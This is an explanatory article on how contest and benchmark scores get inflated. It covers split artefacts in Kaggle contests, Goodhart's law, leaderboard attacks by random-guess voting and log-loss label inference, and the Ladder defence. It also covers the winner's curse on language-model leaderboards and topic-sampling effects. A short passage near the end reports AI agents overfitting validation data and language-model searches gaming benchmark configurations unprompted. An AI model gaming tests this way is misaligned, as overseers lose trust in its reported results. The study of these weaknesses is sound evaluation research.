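Both adjustments move B to the top. If the probabilities after multiplying by 4.5 are right, the expected score is 0.61 for the original order (A, B, C) and 0.81 for the new order (B, A, C). But if the system's original probabilities were right, the switch would lower the expected score from 0.72 to 0.62. Multiplying helps only if the test set contains more unseen answers than the system's probabilities imply.

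The estimate doesn't have to be precise, because any multiplier above 1.67 puts B ahead of A. With the same 40% starting point, true shares of 70% and 80% would require multipliers of 3.5 and 6. This may explain how teams with quite different constants could all gain.

The value of C also depends on how one calculates the 75%. If unseen candidates hold 10% of the probability on one item and 70% on another, or 40% on average, multiplying their probabilities by 4.5 brings their share of the combined total to 75%. But Bayes' rule requires the probabilities for each item to add up to 1. After that rescaling, the unseen shares are 33% and 91%, which average only 62%, and raising the average to 75% takes a C of about 10.5. In practice, a team can try several constants and see which scores best on the public leaderboard.

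When every test label also occurs in the training data, developers can estimate the test frequencies without a leaderboard. They measure the system's error rates on validation data and count its predictions on the unlabelled test items. For example, suppose a classifier labels 80% of opinion pieces and 10% of reports as "opinion" in the validation data, and 24% of all articles in the test set. If s is the true share of opinion pieces in the test set, then 0.8s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.24, so s is 20%. This method doesn't work for a misconception that is missing from the training data, because developers have no labelled examples on which to measure the error rates. They could use invented questions instead, but only if the system made the same errors on those as on real ones.

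No multiplier of this kind changes the order of two unseen misconceptions, so a wrong one ranked above the right one stays above it. The fourth-placed team also changed which candidates reached the reranker, which could help slightly more. Its retriever took the best 25 misconceptions from the full list and added the best 15 from the unseen ones, without duplicates.

A team using the multiplier also needed a strong system. The first-placed team used a 14-billion-parameter reranker to cut the candidates to eight, a 32-billion-parameter one to cut them to five, and a 72-billion-parameter one to put those five in their final order. データアナリティクスラボ lists no adjustment for unseen misconceptions among the methods of either of the top two teams. When entries are close together, though, a difference of 0.007 can move one many places. The Learning Agency's *Case Study* (2025) reports that only 0.007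 separated the winner from the team in 1,000th place in a later contest on mathematical misconceptions.

### The AI-written essay contest

In the essay contest, which ended in January 2024, entrants had to distinguish essays by middle and high school pupils from essays by language models. Entries were scored by AUC. The Learning Agency, an education organisation that helped to run both this contest and Eedi's, describes it in *How Keystrokes Could Curb ChatGPT Plagiarism* as one of the most popular contests ever on Kaggle, with more than 5,000 competitors and $110,000 in prizes.

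The organisers' training essays answered two set prompts and the test essays answered five others, so the two sets shared no topics. Nearly all the training essays were written by humans, and entrants had to find or generate most of their machine-written examples themselves.

During the contest, *LLM: 7 Prompt Training Dataset* provided training data for seven named prompts, including "Car-free cities", "Exploring Venus" and "The Face on Mars". One version had 14,247 human essays and 3,004 generated ones. Its creator, carlmcbrideellis, also generated 4,900 more essays with the language model Mistral 7B, 700 for each prompt, and added a copy with 15% corruption in an attempt to simulate the hidden test set. The organisers' training and test sets still had no topics in common, but an entrant who used such data was training on the test topics.

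Entrants submitted programs that ran on Kaggle with access to the unlabelled test essays, so a program could analyse the whole test set before making any predictions. The entrant who came 21st described a multi-step method that made heavy use of this.

The program trained a classifier to recognise which prompt an essay answered, and applied it to the more than 9,000 test essays. The test file gave each essay a prompt number but not the prompt itself, as the placeholder rows in tddschn's copy of *test_essays* show. The program counted five different numbers, so it took the five prompts its classifier had predicted most often and removed essays on other prompts from its main training set. This adjusts for covariate shift by making the training topics match the test topics.

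Next, it built its vocabulary from the test essays and some generated ones. It used byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit, until it had 5,000 units. The features were sequences of three to seven units, weighted by how often they appeared in an essay and how rare they were in the others. It then trained linear models on these features to separate human from generated essays.

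Fitting the vocabulary to the test texts can help even without their labels. Suppose generated essays about car-free cities often contain "sustainable urban transport" and "it is important to note". A classifier trained on them will give weight to both phrases. Essays about Venus never mention urban transport, so weight on that phrase is useless there. A vocabulary taken from the Venus essays leaves it out, so the classifier has to rely more on "it is important to note", which can appear in essays on either topic. The entrant who came 12th built part of the system using only sequences found in the test set, and gave that part 85% of the weight in the final prediction. The entrant called this tantamount to leaking features from the test set, but saw no reason not to do it on Kaggle.

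The 21st-placed entrant next used pseudo-labelling, which the entrant called the "secret sauce". The program ranked the test essays by their predicted probability of being machine-written, labelled the top 1,000 "AI" and the bottom 1,000 "human", added them to the training data, and trained again. The entrant repeated this several times, each time adding 200 to 250 more essays from each end of the ranking. Pseudo-labelling works if the most confident predictions are nearly all correct, because the system then gets training examples that share the test set's topics, language models and spelling errors. If many of the predictions are wrong, the system trains on its own mistakes.

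| Stage of the 21st-placed entry | Public AUC | Private AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear models with the fitted vocabulary | 0.972–0.977 | about 0.894–0.905 |
| Repeated pseudo-labelling | 0.983 | 0.922 |
| New scores for the 50 most doubtful essays | 0.984 | 0.929 |
| Final choice | 0.986 | 0.932 |
| An alternative that the entrant did not choose | 0.982 | 0.957 |

The later stages improved both the public and private scores, so what the entry had learned applied to both parts of the test set. The gain isn't all due to pseudo-labelling, because the entrant had also added a small language model, DistilRoBERTa, by then. In the alternative that scored 0.957, the entrant used the pseudo-labelled essays as validation data to choose the best version of such a model. The entrant didn't select this alternative because its public score was lower.

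Even so, the final choice scored 0.054 lower on the private leaderboard than on the public one. Losses of this size were common. CLIST's *Standings LLM*, which covers entrants from one country, shows nine whose scores fell by between 0.049 and 0.123. A tenth entrant lost only 0.006, finished eighth with a score of 0.96, and moved up 1,023 places. With thousands of test essays, chance alone would rarely change an AUC by 0.05, so the two parts of the test set probably differed systematically.

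A similar problem arose in an earlier Kaggle contest on Bengali handwriting. *A Large Multi-Target Dataset of Common Bengali Handwritten Graphemes* (2020) describes a test set that included graphemes (the written units of the script) from outside the training distribution. Several teams had entries that did well on the hidden half of the test set, but later over-fitted to the public half and fell in the ranking.

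The sixth-placed entrant in the essay contest took nearly the opposite approach to the one that came 21st. The entrant used the language model Phi-2 to measure how predictable each essay was, reduced the result to a few numbers, and then trained a one-class support vector machine, which learns the region where examples of a single class lie and flags anything outside it. The code that davin11 published in *entropy-based-text-detector* trains this model on the organisers' essays, and the entrant used only the human-written ones.

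Such a model can't learn which words a particular language model uses when it writes about car-free cities, because it has no machine-written essays to learn from and its features contain no words. It depends instead on human essays being similarly predictable across prompts. However, an outside collection of labelled human and machine texts helped the entrant choose the features, so labelled machine writing still influenced the design. One high finish can't show that this approach is better in general, because other highly ranked entries relied on pseudo-labels and the contest had only one test set. But it does show that an entry with no training on the test topics could beat most of the entries that adapted to the test essays.

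### Is this legitimate?

Entrants in these contests could do all of this without breaking any rules. The disagreement is over what can be inferred about the systems from the resulting scores.

Researchers recognise adaptation to unlabelled inputs as a method in its own right. In transductive learning, a system labels a particular set of items and may use all of them, unlabelled, before it answers. In test-time adaptation, a trained system adjusts to the inputs it receives in use. Both make sense whenever the inputs carry information about what has changed. For example, a clinic that sees many more coughing patients in January should raise its estimate of how common flu is.

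The task Eedi described is close to the transductive setting. Eedi had a fixed archive of questions to label, and it could run a system over the whole archive before accepting any answers. If the test questions were a fair sample of that archive, a system that allowed for the frequency of unfamiliar misconceptions would produce better labels. Eedi viewed the third-placed entry favourably, saying that the team had concentrated on robustness and generalisation and describing the scaling factor as "aligning predictions with the test set distribution".

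That description is accurate, but aligning predictions with a test set is not the same as generalising. The 75% figure depends on which questions Eedi put in the training data. kaerururu believed that the company had deliberately kept some misconceptions out of that data because it wanted systems that could cope with unfamiliar cases. If so, Eedi chose the share for the contest. The share would also change once Eedi put the winning systems to use, because the company would presumably train them on all its labelled questions, including those in the test set. If the seventh-placed team was right that every unseen misconception occurred in the test set, none would remain unseen after that training, and there would be nothing to multiply by the constant.

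Adjustments also differ in whether they use information that a real user would have. The essay program used only the texts of the test essays, and any user with a large batch of essays would have those too. The third-placed Eedi team used scores that Kaggle had computed from the hidden labels. A company with unlabelled questions can't get such scores unless it labels a sample by hand. That would be a sensible way to set the multiplier, but the system's cost would then include the labelling.

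An entry that includes a procedure for adapting to new data is arguably more useful than one that includes a fixed constant. The essay program that placed 21st counted and identified the prompts itself, because its developer wanted it to work on other datasets. It could do the same for a new batch of essays if it had training essays on the new prompts. A factor of 0.4 or 4.5 would have to be re-estimated for every new set of questions.

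The procedure's usefulness also depends on how people will use the detector. A teacher with one suspicious essay can't build a vocabulary from 9,000 others or label the 2,000 with the most confident predictions. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) assumes conditions closer to the teacher's, in which developers train a detector once and then use it on unknown topics and unknown language models. Under those conditions, a detector with a strong AUC labelled most human-written text from unfamiliar domains as machine-generated once the researchers set a usable threshold. The Learning Agency reported accuracy of around 99% for the strongest models in the essay contest, but in the same article it expected a truly effective tool to be months or years away from classrooms. Many entrants also expected rapidly evolving AI programs to overcome their detection markers within a few years.

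Fivez, Daelemans and colleagues (2024), in *The CLIN33 Shared Task on the Detection of Text*, cite a similar failure after an earlier contest on machine-written scientific papers. One of the winners found that models trained on the contest data failed on a very similar synthetic dataset. For their own contest, in Dutch and English, Fivez and colleagues gave entrants only a sample of the test data. They also included a "mystery genre", newspaper columns, which they revealed only afterwards, so entrants could prepare for unfamiliar text in general but not for columns.

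Organisers can accept such tuning and still discount the scores it produces. In the later mathematics contest, held in 2025, entrants had to classify pupils' written explanations of their answers. This time the training data and both parts of the test set used the same 15 questions. As yukichi0403, of the seventh-placed team, explained in *MAP-7thplaceSolution* (2025), entrants could use the question number and the pupil's chosen answer to look up whether that answer was correct, without a language model. They could also restrict their predictions to the misconceptions already recorded for each question. The Learning Agency wrote that entrants "appropriately focus on maximizing scores within defined constraints", but warned that this restriction might not work for new questions. It recommended testing the best systems on newly labelled questions.

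## How repeated submissions and selection favour exploits

If one team in twenty finds an exploit, a contest with 20 teams has a 64% chance of including at least one such team, and a contest as large as Eedi's will include about 72 of them. Ranking by score moves up both the teams that used an exploit and those that were lucky. Teams that submit many times have more chances to be lucky.

### Goodhart's law

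The general principle is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. A popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants, and in all of them someone has a goal but can observe only a proxy for it. Contest organisers want systems that are good at the task, and their proxy is the test score.

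In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. For example, an entrant who submits fifty versions of a system that differ only in their random seed, and keeps the best, exploits which items happen to be in the public test set.

In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, the proxy tracks the goal over its ordinary range but not at extreme values. A fake-news detector with an F1 of 0.95 on ISOT has presumably learned more than one with 0.6. But this pattern did not hold near the top of the scale, where the top-scoring system, DistilBERT, did worst on new topics.

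In the causal variant, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes pupils' test scores, which does not improve their learning. The Eedi multipliers similarly raised scores without changing the models.

In the adversarial variant, people with their own aims influence the proxy. According to a well-known story, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. Prize money gives entrants a similar incentive. One researcher reached fourth place in a medical-imaging contest by working out the hidden labels from the scores, without training a classifier. The variants often occur together, and the Eedi multipliers were arguably adversarial too, because entrants chose them to win a prize.

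### Skill, artefact gain and noise

An entry's score is roughly the sum of three parts:

score = skill + artefact gain + noise.

Skill is how well the entry does the task, artefact gain is what it earns from split artefacts, and noise is the luck of which items are in the test set. Suppose three entries have these values, in percentage points:

| Entry | Skill | Artefact gain | Public noise | Public score | Private noise | Private score |
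| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 0 | −0.5 | 79.5 | +0.3 | 80.3 |
| B | 79 | 2 | +0.3 | 81.3 | −0.2 | 80.8 |
| C | 78 | 1 | +2.5 | 81.5 | −0.4 | 78.6 |

A is the most skilled but comes last on the public leaderboard, which C leads mainly through luck. On the private leaderboard, C drops to last place, but A still ranks below B because B's gain from the artefact counts on both leaderboards.

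At 80% accuracy, the standard error (the typical size of the noise) is 1.3 points with 1,000 test items and 0.6 with 4,000. With 1,000 items, it would be unusual for noise to raise a single entry's score by 2.5 points, but not unusual for the luckiest of many entries. If the entries are equally skilled and their noise is independent, the best of 10 scores about 1.9 points too high on average, the best of 100 about 3.2, and the best of 1,000 about 4.1. The real figures are smaller because similar systems tend to fail on the same items.

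Selecting entries by score rewards artefact gain and luck more when the entries are close in skill. Suppose skill, artefact gain and noise vary independently and follow normal distributions, with standard deviations of 2 points for skill and 1 point each for the other two. On average, each part then contributes to an entry's lead in proportion to its variance (4, 1 and 1). If an entry scores 6 points above average, 4 of those points come from skill, 1 from artefacts and 1 from luck, on average. If the standard deviation of skill falls to 0.5, an entry 3 points above average gets only a third of a point of its lead from skill, on average.

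Artefact gains probably don't follow a normal distribution, since most entries gain little and a few may gain a lot. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which the metric is the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, Goodhart's law is only very weak. But if it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation between metric and goal becomes negative among the top values. On a leaderboard where artefact gains had such a tail, higher scores near the top would indicate less skill. It is still an open question whether real artefact gains have tails this thick.

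Selection also happens within teams. Kaggle's public leaderboard shows each entrant's highest public score, as *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) explains, so an entrant with 200 submissions appears with the luckiest one. Researchers also select favourable results outside contests. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 practices that can inflate results, most of them forms of contamination, cherrypicking or misreporting. One is the "golden seed", where a researcher trains with many random seeds and reports the best. In one case, the best of 10,000 seeds gained a spurious 1.82% on ImageNet, a widely used image benchmark. Another is "subset hacking", where a researcher tries different parts of a benchmark until their system wins, and so selects the split instead of the entry. The paper shows that these practices are possible but doesn't estimate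 how common they are.

Kaggle's Higgs boson contest is a clear example of selection on noise. The team that led the public leaderboard had tuned its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team's public score peaked sharply at certain settings, but its private score did not.

Smaller reversals are harder to interpret. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026) describes a contest on reasoning puzzles in which one of Patel's entries scored 0.844 on the public part and 0.860 on the private part, while a reference entry scored 0.856 and 0.832. Choosing by public score would have selected the entry that did worse on the private part. Patel concludes that the reference entry overfitted the public part. However, every score listed is a multiple of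 0.004, which suggests about 250 puzzles in each part. If so, the reference entry led by three puzzles on the public part and trailed by seven on the private part, which could easily be chance.

### A majority vote of random guesses

Blum and Hardt showed that an attacker can climb a public leaderboard without any model. If there are two possible labels, 0 and 1, the attack has three steps:

1. Submit k lists of random labels.
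2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each item, take the label that most of the kept lists give, and submit the result.

If the public part has 100 items, most random lists get between 45 and 55 right, and the ones the attacker keeps average about 54. Each kept list is therefore slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any one item. After 100 submissions, the attacker has about 50 such lists, and their majority vote is right on about 71 items.

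More generally, with n public items, the kept lists beat chance by about 0.4/√n on average. If the attacker keeps m lists, the number of correct votes on an item has a mean of m(1/2 + 0.4/√n) and a standard deviation of about √m/2. The mean is then 0.8√(m/n) standard deviations above the m/2 votes that make a majority. The accuracy of the vote is the chance that a normal variable falls less than that far above its mean, which for small m/n is roughly

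1/2 + 0.32√(m/n).

Since m is about half of k, the gain grows with √(k/n), as Blum and Hardt proved. It doubles with four times as many submissions and halves with four times as many test items. If someone fixes k systems before seeing any scores, the largest error in their scores grows only with √(log k / n).

Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, made the attack more efficient by reversing every label in the lists that scored below 50% instead of discarding those lists, so that every submission contributes. For 1,000 submissions and 1,000 items, the normal approximation gives an accuracy of 79%, and Zheng's simulation reached about 80%.

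This only fits noise, and a private leaderboard exposes it. Blum and Hardt simulated a test set with 4,000 public and 8,000 private labels. The final submission's accuracy stayed at about 50% on the private labels, because the public scores carry no information about them.

Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which is too fine to stop the attack. Blum and Hardt's theorem allows for errors in the reported scores of up to 1/√n, or about 0.016 with 4,000 items. A daily limit on submissions helps more. At five a day, 1,000 submissions from one account would take 200 days.

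### The Ladder

To protect the public leaderboard itself, Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder, an algorithm that reveals less about scores. The organisers choose a step size, such as one percentage point. If a team's new entry beats the best score the team has been shown so far by more than one step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise, it keeps showing the old best. Most random lists don't beat the previous best, so the attacker learns almost nothing from them.

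Blum and Hardt define leaderboard error as the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the score shown and the true performance of the best system submitted so far. With a suitable step size, this error is very likely to be at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3),

whatever strategy the team uses. The number of submissions k appears only inside the logarithm. The proof relies on the fact that scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a step size of η the displayed score can rise only about 1/η times. What a team learns from the leaderboard is only when those rises happened and how large they were. This limits the number of different systems the team could end up submitting, and the standard bound for systems fixed in advance can cover all of them at once. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n).

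The guarantee is too weak to separate close competitors. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Zheng calculates that a precision of 0.1 requires 1,000 test items and a precision of 0.01 requires a million. By the same rule, separating third and fourth place in the wheat contest, which were 0.0001 apart, would require a trillion items.

The Ladder may change little when entrants behave normally. Blum and Hardt applied a version that sets its own step size to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. They also used the private data to compare the public leader with the next nine entries. After correcting for multiple comparisons, only two of the nine differed significantly from the leader.

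The Ladder's guarantee assumes one account per entrant. Zheng shows that the bound grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, and that the Ladder offers no protection against someone who opens a new account for every submission. The Ladder can also fail when the test set is small. In *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) simulated 120 items, split about equally between training, public and final data, with 1,000 features unrelated to the outcome. In each round, the attacker tried adding each feature in turn and kept the last one that improved the displayed score. After ten rounds, the leaderboard showed a mean squared error of about 0.4, though the expected error on the final data was close to 1, no better than predicting the average. They suggest showing an average over random resamples of the test set instead of the score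 itself.

None of these methods removes artefact gain. If an exploit raises a score by two points on a large test set, the Ladder displays the gain as a clear improvement.

### Reading labels from log-loss scores

Some metrics reveal much more per submission than accuracy does. For log-loss, an entry gives a probability for every possible label of every item. The score is the average of −log(p) over all items, where p is the probability the entry gave the true label. Lower is better, and a perfect entry scores 0.

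*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) gives an example with two items and three classes. The attacker chooses probabilities so that the first item adds 2, 1 or about 0.7 to the total log loss, depending on its true class, and the second adds 8, 4 or about 0.02. The nine possible averages are all different. If the leaderboard shows a score of 3, the total is 6, so the first item must belong to class 1 (adding 2) and the second to class 2 (adding 4).

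Whitehill tried this in a 2017 Kaggle contest on cervical cancer screening, whose first stage had 512 test images in three classes. Most submissions tested six images at once, which gives 3⁶ = 729 possible combinations of labels. Images whose labels were still unknown got a probability of 1/3 for each class, so they added a known amount to the log-loss. After 98 rounds, Whitehill had every label, a log-loss of 0.00000 and fourth place out of 848, without downloading the images. The final ranking used a larger test set, and these 512 images made up a quarter of it. Whitehill's entry gave every class equal probability for the remaining images and dropped to 225th, still ahead of 623 other contenders.

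Rounding the scores makes the attack harder. Whitehill also simulated a leaderboard that scored an unknown quarter of 2,048 items. The attacker inferred 93.6% of the labels correctly when scores had five decimal places, but only 38.8% when they had one. Guessing would get 33.3%. Later attacks are stronger. *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (2020) describes how to recover any number of labels from a single score, and *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021) extends the attack to scores with added noise.

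Log-loss also reveals the make-up of the test set, which is more useful for exploiting a split. In the newspaper example, suppose an entrant gives every article a probability of 0.2 of being an opinion piece. If s is the share of opinion pieces, the score is 1.609s + 0.223(1 − s), so a score of 0.362 means that s is 10%. The entrant can repeat this for one subject at a time by giving all articles on other subjects a probability of 0.5, so that their labels don't affect the score. This gives the label frequencies needed for the correction described in the previous section, without the assumption about equal accuracy that the Eedi team's two submissions required. Unlike stolen labels, these frequencies are also useful on the private part if the organisers split the test set at random.

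### The winner's curse on language-model leaderboards

The top score on a leaderboard is inflated even if everyone submits only once. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured it on 14 language-model benchmarks from five families.

One of them was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software-engineering tasks. Xu and colleagues used a February 2026 snapshot with 173 systems. They drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked the systems on those tasks, and calculated how far the top system's score on the draw exceeded its score on all 500. They repeated this 5,000 times, averaged the differences and multiplied the result by √(268/500), because noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. They drew fewer than 500 tasks because the usual method, which draws as many tasks as the benchmark contains, can fail when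 systems are nearly tied.

The same draws show how uncertain each system's rank is. Xu and colleagues put systems in the same tier if their ranges of plausible ranks share at least one position. These are four of their results:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Top score | Adjusted top score | Systems in leading tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |
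| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |

Across all 14 benchmarks, the adjustments ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven. Twelve benchmarks had more than one system in the leading tier. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. A rise that small is weak evidence that the new leader is better.

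To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked systems on a random half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The adjustment reduced the leader's average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. Without the adjustment, halving the inflation would take about four times as many tasks.

The adjustment corrects only for the noise from sampling tasks. Xu and colleagues say that contamination, adaptive submissions and selective reporting can add bias, and a developer who privately tests many variants of a model adds another round of selection. The adjustment doesn't remove artefact gain either. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 code repositories, so a system that happens to suit those repositories has the same advantage in almost every sample of tasks.

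### What 120 Kaggle contests show

Overfitting to public leaderboards seems to be rare in practice, although these attacks and simulations show that it can happen. The main evidence comes from *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, the study by Roelofs and colleagues mentioned in the first section. It covers 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If entrants had overfitted, public scores would have kept rising while private scores levelled off.

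Public and private scores rose together in nearly all of the 34 contests scored by accuracy. In the four with the most submissions (about 5,900 to 35,000 each), the two scores differed by at most about one percentage point for the top 10% of entries. The contests with other metrics looked similar, though Roelofs and colleagues could not measure the statistical uncertainty in those. Some gaps were larger than chance would explain, but even a tiny gap is statistically significant with hundreds of thousands of test items.

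Five accuracy contests had much larger gaps. In one, the organisers had not split the test data into public and private parts at random. In three others, the public or private part had only 90 to 209 items. The fifth had about 4,000 items, but they were brain recordings from seven people, so the effective sample was very small. Among contests with other metrics, some of the exceptions also had non-random splits, and others used different test sets in two stages. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

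When researchers built new test sets for two image benchmarks, accuracy fell by 11–14% on ImageNet and 3–15% on CIFAR-10. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the drop to distribution shift, and *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that improvements on the old test sets largely carried over to the new ones.

One explanation, which Blum and Hardt suggested, is that developers often respond only to clear improvements over their previous best, and so imitate the Ladder without knowing it. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) shows that this protection has limits, because a leaderboard that reports the best result under any weighting of several criteria can leak information about the test set in every round. In controlled attacks on four language-model benchmarks, some entries ranked first on the test set but not on held-out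 data.

The Kaggle evidence also comes from human entrants in 2019 or earlier, and automated systems can try far more variants. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports that AI agents doing machine-learning research overfit when they use the same validation data both to guide a long search and to choose the final result. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) found that searches run by language models produced programs fitted to the particular benchmark configurations, although nobody had told the models to game the test.

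Even where there is no overfitting, there may still be artefact gain. Subtracting the private score from the public one gives

(skill + artefact gain + public noise) − (skill + artefact gain + private noise) = public noise − private noise.

If the public and private parts are random draws from the same pool, an artefact common to both raises both scores by about the same amount, so a private leaderboard can't expose it. Entry B in the example would raise no suspicion, with a public score of 81.3 and a private score of 80.8. Entrants can also adapt to the private items directly when the organisers release them without labels, as the essay contest showed. Roelofs and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote and assume it rarely had large effects.

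If the private part covers different topics from the public part, the gain from artefacts no longer cancels out between the two scores, and the score of an entry tuned to the public topics should drop more than its rivals' scores. One entry's drop isn't enough to show this, because the new topics may be harder for everyone.

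## When a change of topics reorders the ranking, and when it does not

New topics may be harder for every system without changing which one is best, or they may change which one is best while the average score hardly moves. Researchers have found both outcomes, and simple arithmetic explains much of the difference between them.

### The score as a weighted average

A system's accuracy on a test set is the average of its accuracies on the topics, weighted by how common each topic is. If w_t is the share of items on topic t, and a_t and b_t are the accuracies of systems A and B on that topic, then A leads B by

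Σ w_t·a_t − Σ w_t·b_t = Σ w_t·d_t,

where d_t = a_t − b_t is A's lead on topic t alone.

Suppose A classifies 90% of politics articles and 60% of sport articles correctly, while B gets 80% and 75%. A leads by 10 points on politics and trails by 15 on sport.

| Politics / sport | A | B | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% / 20% | 84% | 79% | A leads by 5 |
| 60% / 40% | 78% | 78% | tie |
| 20% / 80% | 66% | 76% | B leads by 10 |

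The tie occurs when A's advantage on politics cancels its disadvantage on sport. If w is the share of politics articles, this happens when 10w = 15(1 − w), which gives w = 0.6.

Neither ranking is wrong, since a newspaper that mostly covers politics should choose A and a sports paper should choose B. A ranking misleads people when the organisers arrived at their mix of topics by accident, or when an entrant found out the mix and tuned a system to it.

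A change of weights can put B ahead only if B leads on at least one topic. When the weights go from w_t to v_t, A's overall lead changes by Σ (v_t − w_t)·d_t, where d_t is A's lead on topic t. This change is at most the share of the test set that changes topic, multiplied by the difference between A's best and worst topic leads. In the example, going from 80/20 to 20/80 changes the topic of 60% of the items, and A's topic leads are 25 points apart, so its overall lead changes by 15 points. If A led by only 1 point overall and its topic leads were 5 points apart, at least 20% of the test set would have to change topic for B to tie.

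This limit depends on how much one system's lead over the other varies between topics, not on how much their accuracies vary. If sport is 30 points harder than politics for both systems, A's lead is the same on both topics and no mix of the topics can reverse it.

### Five topics are a small sample

Organisers often want a handful of topics to represent many others. The topics are then a sample, just as the items are, and a different sample of topics could have produced a different ranking.

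Suppose a benchmark has five equally common topics, and A's true lead over B varies between topics with a standard deviation of 8 points. Even with unlimited items on each topic, the standard error of A's average lead is 8/√5, or about 3.6 points. With a limited number of items, the full formula is

√(σ_topic²/T + σ_item²/n),

where T is the number of topics, n is the total number of items, and σ_item measures how much the two systems' results differ from item to item within a topic. If exactly one of the two systems is right on 20% of the items, σ_item is about 45 points. With 1,000 items on five topics, the standard error is 3.8 points. Collecting 10,000 items on the same five topics only lowers it to 3.6, but spreading the original 1,000 items over 50 topics lowers it to 1.8.

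Five topics also give a poor estimate of how much the lead varies from topic to topic. If the organisers have to estimate the 8-point standard deviation from the same five topics, a 95% confidence interval extends about 10 points either side of the measured lead. If the topics are uneven, with one supplying 60% of the items and the other four 10% each, the test set is equivalent to only 2.5 equal topics (one divided by the sum of the squared shares), and the standard error from topics alone rises to about 5 points.

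None of this applies if the test topics are the only ones that matter. For a newspaper that covers only politics and sport, in known proportions, a system's performance on gardening is irrelevant.

Researchers usually check a ranking's stability by resampling the test items, which leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of topics. For example, when Xu and colleagues resampled SWE-bench Verified to measure the winner's curse, every draw came from the same 12 code repositories.

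A leaderboard's top entry can look secure under resampling and still rank lower on different queries. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *MS MARCO*, examined a leaderboard for systems that rank documents in response to a query. When they resampled its 5,793 public queries 1,000 times, the top entry came first in 91.2% of the samples and never fell below third. Every entry had also answered 45 further queries that did not count towards the public score. These came from TREC, an evaluation contest run by the US standards agency NIST. On them, the top entry's expected rank was third or fourth, depending on the metric. It was fifth or sixth when Craswell and colleagues replaced the benchmark's sparse labels with NIST's more thorough ones.

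Some of this fall may be due to chance, because 45 queries is a small sample. Some of the rivals may also have trained on NIST's labels from the previous year, which would have helped them on the new test. The larger differences remained, with the organisers' baseline significantly worse than the top entry on every version of the test.

Craswell and colleagues also cite an older study in which Zobel and Moffat compared many search methods on six kinds of data. No method was clearly best, and "success in one domain was a poor predictor for success in another".

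### Topic leakage and the HITS experiment

A topic-disjoint split should make rankings more trustworthy, because a system can't exploit topics it has never seen. As the first section described, topic leakage weakens this protection in authorship verification. Sawatphol and colleagues tested whether rankings become more stable when the topics overlap less.

They used the PAN fan fiction, which has about 50,000 authors. Their method, Heterogeneity-Informed Topic Sampling (HITS), selects a smaller set of fandoms that are as unlike one another as possible:

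1. Turn each text into a vector (a list of numbers) with Sentence-BERT, a language model that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Average the vectors within each fandom.
2. Start with the fandom that is, on average, least similar to all the others.
3. Give each remaining fandom a leakage score, which is its mean similarity to the fandoms chosen so far multiplied by its highest similarity to any one of them. Add the fandom with the lowest score.
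4. Repeat step 3 until there are m fandoms, and discard the rest.

The multiplication in step 3 penalizes a fandom that is very similar to even one of those already chosen. Suppose one candidate has similarities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.60 to three chosen fandoms, and a second has 0.75 to all three. The first has the lower mean (0.72 against 0.75), but a text about it would closely resemble texts about one chosen fandom. Its leakage score is 0.68 against 0.56 for the second, so HITS picks the second.

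In the main experiment, Sawatphol and colleagues selected 70 fandoms with HITS and drew five more sets of 70 at random. They divided each set into ten groups of seven fandoms and tested on each group in turn, after training on the other 63. Each round had just over 41,000 pairs of texts for training and about 4,500 for testing.

The random sets had obvious leaks. Their most similar pairs of training and test fandoms included "X-Men: Evolution" with "X-Men: The Movie" and "Star Wars" with "Star Wars: The Clone Wars", at similarities of 0.96 to 0.97. The most similar pair in the HITS set was "Girl Meets World" and "One Tree Hill", at 0.87.

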